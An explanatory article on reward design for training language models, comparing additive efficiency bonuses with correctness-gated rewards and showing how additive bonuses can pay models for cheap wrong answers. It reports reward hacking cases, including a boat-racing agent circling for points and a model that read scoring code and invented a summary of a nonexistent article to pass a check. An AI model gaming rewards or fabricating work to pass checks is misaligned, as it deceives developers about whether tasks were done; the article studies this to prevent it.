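# Rewarding efficiency only when the task is done: correctness-gated rewards and reward hacking

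## Rewards, shaping and proxies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it to teach large language models mathematics, programming and the use of outside tools. They often want the model both to complete the task and to do so efficiently, with few tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), few tool calls or little computing time. One way to encourage both is a correctness-gated reward, which gives credit for efficiency only when the attempt succeeds.

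The demand for efficiency rewards comes partly from the success of training without them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on the 2024 edition of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, though the reward did not depend on length. Some of the extra text was useful, since the model had learned to check its steps and try other approaches. But the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, still reasoned at excessive length about simple questions, which made its answers more expensive to generate.

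### One problem, four answers

Suppose a model receives a maths problem whose answer is 84. It writes out its reasoning and puts a final answer in a box, and a program compares the box with an answer key. Every token costs money, and the developer regards 1,000 tokens as the most that a response should use. Here are four responses the model might give (the numbers are invented):

| Response | Tokens | Final answer | c | e |
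|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 84 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 300 | 84 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 700 | 48 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D | 50 | 12 | 0 | 0.95 |

The correctness check is the test, key or judge that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. Here it is the program with the answer key. Its result is the primary objective, c, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The secondary objective, e, is an efficiency score from 0 (least efficient) to 1 (most efficient). In this example, e = 1 − (tokens used / 1,000), but a developer could also base it on tool calls or milliseconds.

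A policy is the model's way of acting, written as probabilities over its possible responses. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the classical terms of reinforcement learning to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one whole response. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response.

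A policy's expected reward is the average reward over its responses, weighted by their probabilities. Say the policy produces A 30% of the time, B 20%, C 40% and D 10%. If the reward is c, the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With this reward, the expected reward always equals the success rate p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, so maximising it means succeeding as often as possible, regardless of how many tokens each attempt uses. If the model produced B whenever it now produces A, it would save an average of 180 tokens per attempt, but its expected reward would still be 0.5.

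The developer picks a positive weight, w, that sets how much efficiency can add to the reward. The additive reward is c + w·e. A gated reward counts e only if the task was done, for example c·(1 + w·e). With a large enough w, the additive reward is higher for D than for A. Adding is nonetheless the natural first thing to try, and Guo and colleagues added their correctness and formatting rewards at equal weight. Yang and colleagues report that developers who must balance several objectives typically resort to fixed weighted sums.

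### Proxies and what goes wrong with them

Both c and e are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the developer wants. The token count stands in for the bill. The answer key stands in for whether the model solved the problem, but it is compared only with the boxed answer, so a lucky guess scores the same as a proof. Guo and colleagues accepted this compromise deliberately. They left the reasoning itself unconstrained, and they scored reasoning tasks with a crude rule instead of a neural network because the rule is harder to fool. They had seen models learn to exploit neural scorers during large-scale training.

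A toy example makes it easy to see how badly a proxy can fail. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a cleaning robot in a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. The true objective is dirt delivered to the bin, and the proxy is a simple sensor's count of the cells that do not look dirty. The robot can raise that count at once by throwing a rug over the dirt. Osei wrote two fixed policies by hand and ran them on 20 layouts. The policy that hid the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 on the true objective, while the policy that delivered it to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. A robot that then learned from the sensor's reward ended with a sensor score of 23 and no deliveries. This last result comes from one fixed layout, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

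People use the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" loosely. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the second term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and give the example of a student who copies another's homework to get the mark. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploited evaluation, including one that a finished model encounters in use.

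*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines "doing worse" relative to the policy from before the optimisation. In that paper, a proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the starting policy did. (Skalse, Howe and colleagues had earlier given a stricter account of when a proxy is safe to optimise at all, discussed later.) In the maths example, suppose the answer key is sound and a model starts with p = 0.5. If it trains on some mixture of c and e and finishes with a higher reward but p = 0.4, it has hacked the mixture. Anyone who watched only the combined reward would have seen an improvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward for this reason, which here means logging c and e individually as well as the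 combined reward.

The correctness check can also have flaws, and language models do exploit them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a set of small data-entry tasks in which one task file was empty. The scoring code checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code and then made up a summary of a nonexistent article, which the check would have recorded as a success.

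The same experimenters compared four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and in every pair the later model gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may come from greater competence, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat. The increase is still a reason to be careful about what one adds to a reward.

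### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Reinforcement learning designers have long added small extra rewards for signs of progress, because the real reward often comes so rarely that a learner acting at random gets almost nothing to learn from. This is called reward shaping. A well-known problem is that the agent may collect the extra rewards without completing the task. Yang and colleagues retell the case of a boat-racing game that rewarded collecting items as well as winning. The trained agent circled a small area, picking up the same items again and again, and never finished the race.

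Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that cannot do this. Choose any function φ that assigns a number to each state, and call it the potential. It might be a rough estimate of how close the model is to a solution. Whenever the learner moves from a state s to a next state s′, pay it

γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth now. The bonus is the discounted change in potential.

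Take an episode of three steps, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The second bonus comes one step late, so it counts γ times, and the third counts γ² times:

- step 1: γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³φ(s₃) − γ²φ(s₂)

In the sum of the three lines, γφ(s₁) and γ²φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀). By convention, the potential at the end of an episode is zero, however the episode ended, so the total is −φ(s₀). The learner's actions don't affect this amount, which depends only on the starting state.

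Suppose γ is 1, as it is in nearly all language model training according to Yang and colleagues, and the potential goes from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.9 and then to 0 at the end. The bonuses are +0.4, +0.3 and −0.9, which add up to −0.2. A weaker response with potentials of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0 gets bonuses of −0.1, +0.2 and −0.3, which also add up to −0.2. The bonuses give feedback along the way, but they shift every policy's total by the same amount, so the policy that was best without them is still best. An agent gains nothing by going in circles, because the bonuses around a loop add up to zero.

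*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also gives the converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the reward, except rescaling it by a positive factor, may make a worse policy optimal.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimum of the original reward, even when that optimum is bad. Osei used it to help the cleaning robot find its way around, and the robot still hid the dirt.

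Yang and colleagues list rewards for response length under shaping, alongside rewards for format and style, which is fair in the loose sense of the word. Shaping in the strict sense leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whereas an efficiency bonus is meant to change which policy is best. Under c alone, a policy that always gives A and a policy that always gives B both have an expected reward of 1. The developer prefers B, so the bonus has to remove the policy that always gives A from the set of best policies.

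A potential-based length penalty cancels out by the end of the episode. Suppose the potential is minus the number of tokens written so far, with γ = 1, so that each token subtracts one point from the reward. After two tokens, the model has lost two points. When the episode ends, the potential returns to zero, and the last step adds both points back. The penalty remains only if we omit that final adjustment, but then the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

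So efficiency needs a different guarantee. The bonus may remove policies from the set of best ones, as it should remove "always A", but it should never add one. A policy that always answers like D, with 50 tokens and the wrong number, must stay out of the set no matter how short its answers are.

### How training turns rewards into pressure

A ranking of policies is one half of the matter. The other half is the training procedure, which never sees a policy's expected reward directly and works from a handful of sampled responses. The method that recurs here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and Guo and colleagues used for DeepSeek-R1. For each question the current policy produces a group of responses, 64 of them in the first work and 16 in the second. The correctness check or some other scorer gives each response i a reward rᵢ. Its advantage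 is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token of the response receives that same advantage. The update makes the tokens more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two further terms keep a single update from moving the policy too far.

If A, B, C and D form one group and the reward is c, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. The differences from the mean are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Each squares to 0.25, so the standard deviation is √0.25 = 0.5. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

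Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing the summed squares by three instead of four, which makes the advantages about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) notes that this choice affects the estimate. The paper also sets a small minimum for the divisor, because the standard deviation is zero when all rewards in a group are equal. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from it when c is the only reward.

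An advantage compares a response with the other responses to the same question, so it has no meaning outside that group. If only one of the four responses had been right, it would have received an advantage of about +1.73, and the wrong ones would each have received about −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Subtracting the mean cancels any amount added equally to every reward in the group. The telescoped shaping bonus is the same for all four responses, since they start from the same prompt, so adding it to their total rewards would not change their advantages.

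An efficiency bonus does not disappear, because it differs between responses. This makes it both useful and risky. At present A and B both get +1, so the model has no incentive to prefer B, which is a third as long. Rewarding them differently requires a term in e, but that term will also apply to C and D, where brevity has no merit. Can a reward favour B over A without teaching the model that brevity can substitute for a right answer?

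## How an added efficiency bonus pays for failure

The simplest way to reward efficiency is to add a bonus for it, so that every response earns c + w·e. With w = 0.5, the four answers to the maths problem earn 1.05 (A), 1.35 (B), 0.15 (C) and 0.475 (D). B now scores higher than A, as the developer wanted, and both right answers still score well above both wrong ones. But D, a wrong answer of 50 tokens, earns about three times as much as C, which went wrong after 700 tokens of reasoning and may have made only one mistake.

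With w = 2, D earns 1.9 and A earns 1.2, so a wrong answer outscores a right one. A gain on the secondary objective makes up for a loss on the primary one. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "compensatory effect" of additive rewards. The length term is a separate source of reward that a model can earn without getting better at the task.

e means little without c. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that generates queries for a recommender system, points out that short responses can have good or bad causes. Sometimes it is clear what the user wants, and sometimes the model has ignored the input and fallen back on a query that many people make. The extra text in a longer response may likewise be mere repetition or a necessary step of reasoning. A token counter gives responses of the same length the same score,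 whatever the reason for their length.

### When guessing beats trying

A weight of 2 is easy to avoid. A more serious problem appears when we compare policies instead of single responses, because even a policy that makes a full attempt at the task will sometimes fail.

The average additive reward of a policy is p + w·e, where p is its success rate and e is now its average efficiency over all attempts, failed ones included. Take a careful policy with success rate p₁ and efficiency e₁, and a cheap one with p₂ and e₂. The cheap policy earns more if

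p₂ + w·e₂ > p₁ + w·e₁,

which rearranges to

w·(e₂ − e₁) > p₁ − p₂.

The more efficient policy earns a higher expected reward when w times its gain in efficiency exceeds its loss in success rate. The two policies earn the same expected reward when w = (p₁ − p₂) / (e₂ − e₁).

Now put in some invented numbers for a hard question. Trying means working through the problem, which succeeds 30% of the time and always has an efficiency of 0.2. Guessing means writing down a number at once, which succeeds 2% of the time and has an efficiency of 1. The break-even weight is 0.28 / 0.8 = 0.35. At w = 0.5 the rewards are as follows:

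| | Success rate | Reward for a success | Reward for a failure | Average additive reward | Average gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Guessing | 0.02 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

The additive reward is higher for guessing than for trying, even though guessing solves one fifteenth as many problems. The gated reward, c·(1 + w·e), is eleven times as high for trying as for guessing.

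To see where the difference comes from, split each additive average into the part earned on successes and the part earned on failures. Trying earns 0.30 × 1.10 = 0.33 on successes and 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 on failures. Guessing earns 0.02 × 1.50 = 0.03 on successes and 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49 on failures. About 94% of the reward for guessing is therefore payment for wrong answers. The amounts earned on successes are exactly the gated rewards, and this is true in general:

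c + w·e = c·(1 + w·e) + (1 − c)·w·e.

The last term is zero for a success and w·e for a failure. It is the only difference between the two rewards.

### A safe-looking weight

At w = 0.5, guessing still wins on average, even though every success scores higher than every failure. The lowest reward for a success is 1, for a right answer with no efficiency, while a wrong answer with maximum efficiency gets only w. The margin between these two rewards is 1 − w, or 0.5 here, and it stays positive for any weight below 1, so a developer might reasonably have thought that w = 0.5 was safe.

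The higher reward for success does not make trying the better choice, because the model can't guarantee that an attempt will succeed. 70% of its attempts fail and earn 0.10, while a failed guess earns 0.50. Successes are too rare to make up the difference. Checking that every right answer outscores every wrong one will not catch this problem, so a developer also has to compare average rewards.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) shows how a current design can run into this problem. For each question, its method compares the accuracy of shorter and longer reasoning. If shorter reasoning does better, the reward is c minus the response's length as a fraction of the maximum. If longer reasoning does better, the method adds the fraction instead, and if there is no difference, the reward is c alone. The length fraction runs from 0 to 1, as c does, although the paper describes correctness as the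 principal term and length as a secondary signal. When the reward penalises length, it equals an additive reward with w = 1, apart from a constant. A right answer of maximum length then earns 0, and a wrong answer of a few tokens earns only slightly less. When the reward encourages length, a wrong answer padded to the maximum earns 1, about the same as a very short right one.

Comparing accuracies gives some protection, since the penalty applies only to questions where brevity seems to help. But a bare guess may be far shorter than the responses used in that comparison, and it would receive the most reward from the length term.

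Some disagreement between c and a reward that includes efficiency is unavoidable. In *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of rewards hackable if changing the policy can raise one while lowering the other. They show that, once we allow policies that mix responses in any proportions, two rewards can avoid being hackable only if one of them is constant (leaving aside pairs that rank all policies identically). This result applies to gated rewards too. In practice, it matters which policies a reward ranks in the wrong order, and the additive reward misranks some policies that solve almost nothing.

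### Why a smaller weight is no general cure

The obvious response is to turn the weight down. In the example, any weight below 0.35 makes trying the better policy. But the break-even weight depends on the success rate, and the success rate depends on the question. Suppose the efficiencies stay at 0.2 and 1 and a guess never succeeds. The break-even weight is then p / 0.8:

| Success rate of trying | Weight above which guessing wins |
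|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 0.01 | 0.0125 |

A training set contains questions of all these kinds, and the same weight applies to all of them. A weight of 0.1 is harmless on a question that the model gets right half the time, but it is eight times too high for one that the model gets right once in a hundred attempts. Setting the weight low enough for the hardest questions may not be possible, because if the model currently never solves a question, any positive weight makes guessing the better policy on it.

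GRPO makes matters worse because its normalization cancels the bonus's weight, w. Suppose a group consists of three attempts at solving the problem and one guess, and all four are wrong. Their rewards are 0.2w, 0.2w, 0.2w and w, with a mean of 0.4w and a standard deviation of about 0.35w. The advantages are therefore about −0.58 for each attempt and +1.73 for the guess, whether w is 0.5 or 0.0001. The guess gets the same advantage as a lone right answer would if c were the only reward.

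Li, Lou and colleagues express an additive advantage, before division by the group's standard deviation, as the response's deviation from the group mean on correctness, c, plus a weight w times its deviation on the length term. When every response in the group fails, the deviation on c is zero and only the length part remains. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels w. At a success rate of 0.01, three attempts all fail 97% of the time, so nearly every group of three on that question would reinforce guessing.

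Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, worked out how far this shifts the break-even point. Their model has a hard behaviour, which earns the primary reward with probability p and never earns the bonus, and an easy behaviour, which always earns the bonus and never the primary reward. (There is also a useless third behaviour, which earns nothing.) The gap in efficiency is 1, so the break-even formula gives a weight of p. They then calculated the average GRPO update exactly for groups of eight, repeated it many times, and looked for the largest weight at which the hard behaviour still won. They did this from two starting points, one in which the model chose the hard behaviour 85% of the time and one in which it chose the easy behaviour 60% of the time:

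| Success rate of the hard behaviour | Break-even weight by average reward | Largest safe weight under GRPO, mostly hard at the start | Largest safe weight under GRPO, mostly easy at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A 1 in the GRPO columns means that every weight below 1 was safe, and a 0 means that even a weight of 0.001 was too high. The highest safe weight under GRPO is above the formula's when the task is easy and far below it when the task is hard. At success rates of 0.2 and below, no tested weight was safe from either starting point. These are calculations on a toy model with three behaviours, but the cancellation described above causes the results and would occur in the same way with a real language model.

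Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, restores the break-even weight of p in the toy model. The weight then keeps its meaning, but a weight low enough for hard questions has very little effect on easy ones. At w = 0.01, answer B scores only 0.006 more than answer A, although B is a third as long.

Li, Woo and colleagues also prove that training settles on the easy behaviour when the two rewards have equal weight. In their experiments with language models, giving the easier reward less weight often only delayed this collapse. *GDPO* (2026) likewise reports that models often maximise the easier of two rewards at the expense of the harder one.

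### The boat that did not finish

The best-known case of a side reward displacing the task is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which Yang and colleagues retell. Most people would take the goal of the game, CoastRunners, to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal well enough and included the game in an internal benchmark.

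The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

The boat earned points for hitting targets rather than for efficiency, and its reward was even more lopsided than c + w·e because it had no separate term for finishing. Adding one might not have helped. If finishing were worth 1,000 points and each lap of the lagoon 30, 34 laps would earn more than finishing, and the boat could keep going. An efficiency score cannot exceed 1, whereas the points in the lagoon were limited only by time. Krakovna and colleagues class the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based.

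If the points had counted only when the boat crossed the finish line, an agent that circled until time ran out would have scored nothing, so the strategy that OpenAI saw would no longer have worked. But the agent could still have circled for as long as the clock allowed and then finished, because hitting targets would still have been the way to score more. Getting the boat to race would also have required a different secondary objective, such as a short finishing time. The gate could have caused a problem early in training, since an untrained agent that never reached the line would score zero every time and learn nothing.

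OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, having people give feedback on episodes, and training on many racing games so that the agent might learn a common-sense idea of what a race is for. It did not suggest gating the reward.

### The case for adding

Additive rewards have advantages. They are simple, don't require a decision about what counts as a success, and work unchanged when c is a graded score. They also give the model something to learn from when every response in a group fails, which c alone does not. Failures also cost money, so a developer may prefer a model that fails in 50 tokens to one that fails in 10,000. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* used a fixed additive penalty as a probe. The penalty briefly led the model to predict the query directly, with little visible reasoning, but this behavior was not stable under continued pressure without a gate on quality.

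The additive reward is correct if the developer really would trade successes for savings at the rate w. Suppose a solved problem is worth $1 and using the full token budget costs 50 cents, so the true rate is w = 0.5. Over 100 attempts, a model that tries solves 30 problems and uses 80 full token budgets, producing $30 of value for $40, a loss of $10. A model that guesses solves two problems and spends nothing, for a gain of $2. A developer with those prices should want the model to guess, which is what the additive reward teaches.

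Whether the switch to guessing counts as reward hacking therefore depends on what the developer wants, and Li, Woo and colleagues say so explicitly in their definition. If only success matters, the switch is hacking whenever trying succeeds more often than guessing. If savings matter too, it is hacking only when their true value to the developer is below the break-even rate, which is 0.35 in the trying-or-guessing example. If a developer trains with w = 0.5, a model that switches to guessing is hacking if the true value of savings is only 0.1, but is behaving as intended if that value is 0.6.

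This defence works for a finished model whose success rates will not change, but it is much weaker during training. GRPO does not preserve the developer's rate, since the weight cancels in every group without a success. Training is also meant to raise the success rate, while the expected additive reward for trying depends on the current one. If we treat DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME scores, 15.6% before training and 77.9% after it, as the success rate on a single question, and suppose again that guessing never works and saves 0.8 in efficiency, the break-even weight would have been about 0.2 at the start and about 0.97 at the end. With w = 0.5, guessing would have been the better policy at the start and trying the better one by the end, but a model that had learned to guess early would have produced few worked solutions to learn from.

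## Gated rewards and the properties they need

A gated reward such as c·(1 + w·e) gives failed attempts no reward for efficiency, which removes the incentive to guess that the additive reward creates. With w = 0.5, the four answers to the maths problem score 1.05 (A), 1.35 (B), 0 (C) and 0 (D). B still scores higher than A, but the 50-token wrong answer no longer scores higher than the 700-token one.

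Published gates look quite different from one another, though some of the differences are only notation. As long as every attempt either succeeds or fails, with nothing in between, we can write any reward based on c and e as

R = c·u(e) + (1 − c)·v(e),

where u(e) is what a success of efficiency e earns and v(e) is what a failure of that efficiency earns. The additive reward has u(e) = 1 + w·e and v(e) = w·e. A reward is gated when v is a constant, so that a failed attempt gains nothing by being cheap. Designers of gated rewards then differ in their choice of u.

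### One gate in several notations

The most direct way to program a gate is with a conditional bonus, which makes the reward 1 + w·e if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the correctness check is pass-or-fail, with c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, this is equivalent to the product c·(1 + w·e).

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, start from 1 and take something off for length:

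c·(1 − α·f), with f = σ((length − mean) / standard deviation).

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the lengths of the model's correct responses to the same question. σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The strength α is at least 0 and less than 1, and the models were trained with values from 0.05 to 0.4. If A and B are the only correct responses, then their mean length is 600 tokens and the standard deviation is 300, so A is one standard deviation above the mean and B is one below. That gives f = 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B, and with α = 0.2 the rewards are 0.85 and 0.95. Because the formula compares a response only with other correct responses to the same question, a long solution to a hard problem does not lose reward just because easier problems have shorter solutions.

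This discount is a conditional bonus in another form. Let e = 1 − f. Then

1 − α·f = (1 − α) + α·e = (1 − α)·(1 + w·e), with w = α / (1 − α).

A discount of α = 0.2 is the same as a bonus with w = 0.25, apart from a constant factor, and α = 0.4 is the same as w = 0.67. Arora and Zanette write their reward as a product, while Li, Lou and colleagues list it among the additive designs, and both descriptions are accurate.

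The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes using the discount to train a production model. The developers wanted a version that answers without thinking aloud, so they reduced the reward for correct responses that contained many words such as "wait" and "hmm". The multiplier had three tiers, with lower values for higher counts. Near the end of training, the average response to a maths problem contained 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the discount. The difference per thousand characters was smaller, 0.21 compared with 0.75, because the responses were also shorter.

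*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) gives correct and incorrect answers separate length penalties and describes the gate as the case where the penalty on incorrect answers is zero. Researchers had found that this setting made training more stable in an earlier method, Short-RL, but according to the 2026 paper, the reason remained an open question.

Efficiency can also be relative. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, train agents that complete tasks over many steps, and they compare every successful attempt at a task with every other successful attempt at it. Where attempt i took Tᵢ steps and attempt j took Tⱼ, attempt i scores

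σ((log Tⱼ − log Tᵢ) / τ).

With the default of τ = 0.1, a 10-step attempt scores 0.72 against an 11-step attempt, which scores 0.28. Each successful attempt receives a bonus equal to its average score times a weight, on top of the reward for the task, and failed attempts receive no bonus. The two scores in a pair always add up to 1, so the bonuses for successful attempts average half the weight, however short those attempts become. If only one attempt succeeds, it has nothing to be compared with and receives exactly half the weight.

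Other designs are pure products, with no 1 in front of the efficiency term. L1, a method that Aggarwal and Welleck published in 2025, gives the model a token budget in the prompt. Its LCPO-Max reward is

c·clip(a·(budget − tokens) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where a is a small positive number and "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. A right answer that uses exactly its budget earns 0.5. OTC-PO, a method for teaching models to use tools sparingly, likewise multiplies correctness by a score for tool economy.

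Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, used something between a gate and a plain sum. Li, Lou and colleagues reproduce its length term as

s = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

where "shortest" and "longest" refer to the group of responses to the same question. The term runs from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A right answer earns 1 + w·s. A wrong answer earns w·s if s is negative and 0 otherwise, so it can lose reward by being long but cannot gain any by being short. This is half a gate.

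### Six properties

A gate is supposed to put success first and let efficiency decide between successes. For a single attempt, that takes six properties:

1. Failures earn nothing for efficiency.
2. Every success outscores every failure by a margin.
3. A success with e = 0 still earns a clear reward.
4. Among successes, more efficiency earns more.
5. The efficiency term has a bounded range.
6. A failure scores zero.

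The half-gate fails the first of these. With w = 0.5, the four answers earn 0.75 (A), 1.10 (B), −0.13 (C) and 0 (D), so the 50-token guess again earns more than the serious attempt that went wrong. Suppose trying always produces the longest response in the group and succeeds with probability p, while guessing always produces the shortest and never succeeds. Trying then earns p − 0.5w on average and guessing earns 0, so guessing earns more once w exceeds 2p. This threshold is double the additive reward's, but w must still be below 0.02 for a question that the model solves once in a hundred attempts. Li, Lou and colleagues tried this reward and report that training collapsed.

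A reward can break the same rule in the opposite direction. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called Autothink, whose reward falls with length for correct answers and rises with length for incorrect ones. This is meant to encourage a thorough attempt when the model is failing. But length doesn't distinguish thorough work from padding, so a model that is likely to fail can get a higher reward by padding its answer.

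When all failures score zero, the second and third properties are the same, because the margin is whatever the most wasteful success earns. A pure product can easily lack both. Under LCPO-Max, a right answer that overshoots its budget by 0.5/a tokens or more earns 0, exactly like a wrong one. This is reasonable if the budget is a hard limit and an answer that exceeds it is useless. But if the budget is only a preference, the model can turn its most wasteful successes into failures without losing any reward.

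Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, have a softer product with a similar problem. They train web-search agents with correctness times a tool factor times a brevity factor. The tool factor compares an attempt's tool calls, C, with the fewest calls in any successful attempt at the same question, Cₘᵢₙ:

δ = (C − Cₘᵢₙ) / Cₘᵢₙ, tool factor = 2·exp(−δ) / (1 + exp(−δ)).

The success with the fewest calls gets a factor of 1. A success with twice as many calls gets 0.54, and one with four times as many gets 0.09. The brevity factor has the same form but counts tokens, so a success with four times the calls and four times the tokens gets a reward of 0.009, while a failure gets 0.

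The formula behaves worse when one attempt succeeds without any tools, because Cₘᵢₙ is then zero. To avoid dividing by zero, Xie and colleagues add a tiny constant to the divisor and suggest 10⁻⁸. Any attempt with even one tool call then has a δ of 100 million or more, and its tool factor is effectively zero. Xie and colleagues want agents to stop searching for things they already know, but the correctness check cannot distinguish knowledge from luck. A single lucky guess in the group would therefore wipe out the reward of every attempt that looked the answer up.

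Taking the smaller of the two scores, min(c, e), also lacks a reward floor for correct answers. A failure earns min(0, e) = 0, and a success earns min(1, e) = e. A correct answer with zero efficiency therefore earns nothing, and answer A earns 0.1. With a pass-or-fail check, this reward is the same as c·e. Adding 1 to the efficiency factor, as in c·(1 + w·e), fixes the problem.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes another way to protect long correct responses, called DRPO. It weights correct responses according to their length and normalises the weights among correct responses only, so a correct response always gets a positive training signal, however long it is.

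The fourth property is the reason for having an efficiency term at all, but it does little harm if extra efficiency sometimes earns no extra reward, as long as a more efficient success never earns less than a wasteful one. LCPO-Max stops rewarding savings once a response is far enough under budget, and the Mellum2 multiplier is the same for all responses within a tier. Limiting the reward can even help. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* notes that the reward for shortening correct answers was capped in training another model, Light-R1, to prevent their length from collapsing early.

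The bounded range is where the sigmoid in Arora and Zanette's formula matters. It keeps f below 1, so no correct answer can earn less than 1 − α, however long it is. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also standardises the length of correct responses but leaves out the sigmoid. Its length term is

−α·(1 − exp(−α·n)) · (length − mean) / standard deviation,

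where n is the number of correct responses in the group. Suppose that 16 responses are correct, that 15 of them have the same length and that one is longer. The long one then lies √15 ≈ 3.87 standard deviations above the mean. With α = 0.3 (an invented value), its length term is −1.15. If we add that to the reward of 1 for a correct answer, it earns −0.15, which is less than the 0 for a wrong answer. The result is the same whether the long response has 10,000 extra tokens or one, since the standard deviation shrinks along with the difference. Real groups are rarely this uniform, but a designer shouldn't have to rely on that.

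Some gates cover a secondary objective other than efficiency. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, train models to answer questions about images, and their secondary objective is the share of a response's intermediate results that match a validated solution. The reward is the sum of three parts:

- 0.10 for a valid format
- 0.25 for a right answer
- 0.75 times the share of matching steps, for right answers only, raised by 15% if the last step agrees with the stated answer

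Li, Sun and Zhao point out that the gate prevents steps that match the reference solution from making up for a wrong answer. Right answers have a floor of 0.25 because a valid solution by another route may match none of the reference steps. The format term is outside the gate, so a wrong answer can still receive 0.10.

The table compares the forms. Its last column divides the margin by the spread, which is the difference in reward between the best and worst success. This is because multiplying every reward by ten would make the margin ten times as large without changing anything that matters.

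| Reward | Failures earn | Successes earn | Margin | Margin / spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, w = 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half-gate (Kimi k1.5), w = 0.5 | −0.25 to 0 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Conditional bonus, w = 0.5 | 0 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Discount (Arora and Zanette), α = 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Clipped product (LCPO-Max) | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Triple product (Xie and colleagues) | 0 | just above 0 to 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
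| min(c, e) | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gated steps (Li, Sun and Zhao) | 0 to 0.10 | 0.25 to 1.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Only the conditional bonus and the discount have all six properties, and they are the same reward with different constants. For the conditional bonus, the last column is 1/w, so setting w to 0.25 makes success count for four times as much as the whole range of efficiency. The ranking covers only finished attempts, so even under these two rewards, a policy whose success is uncertain may still trade some successes for efficiency.

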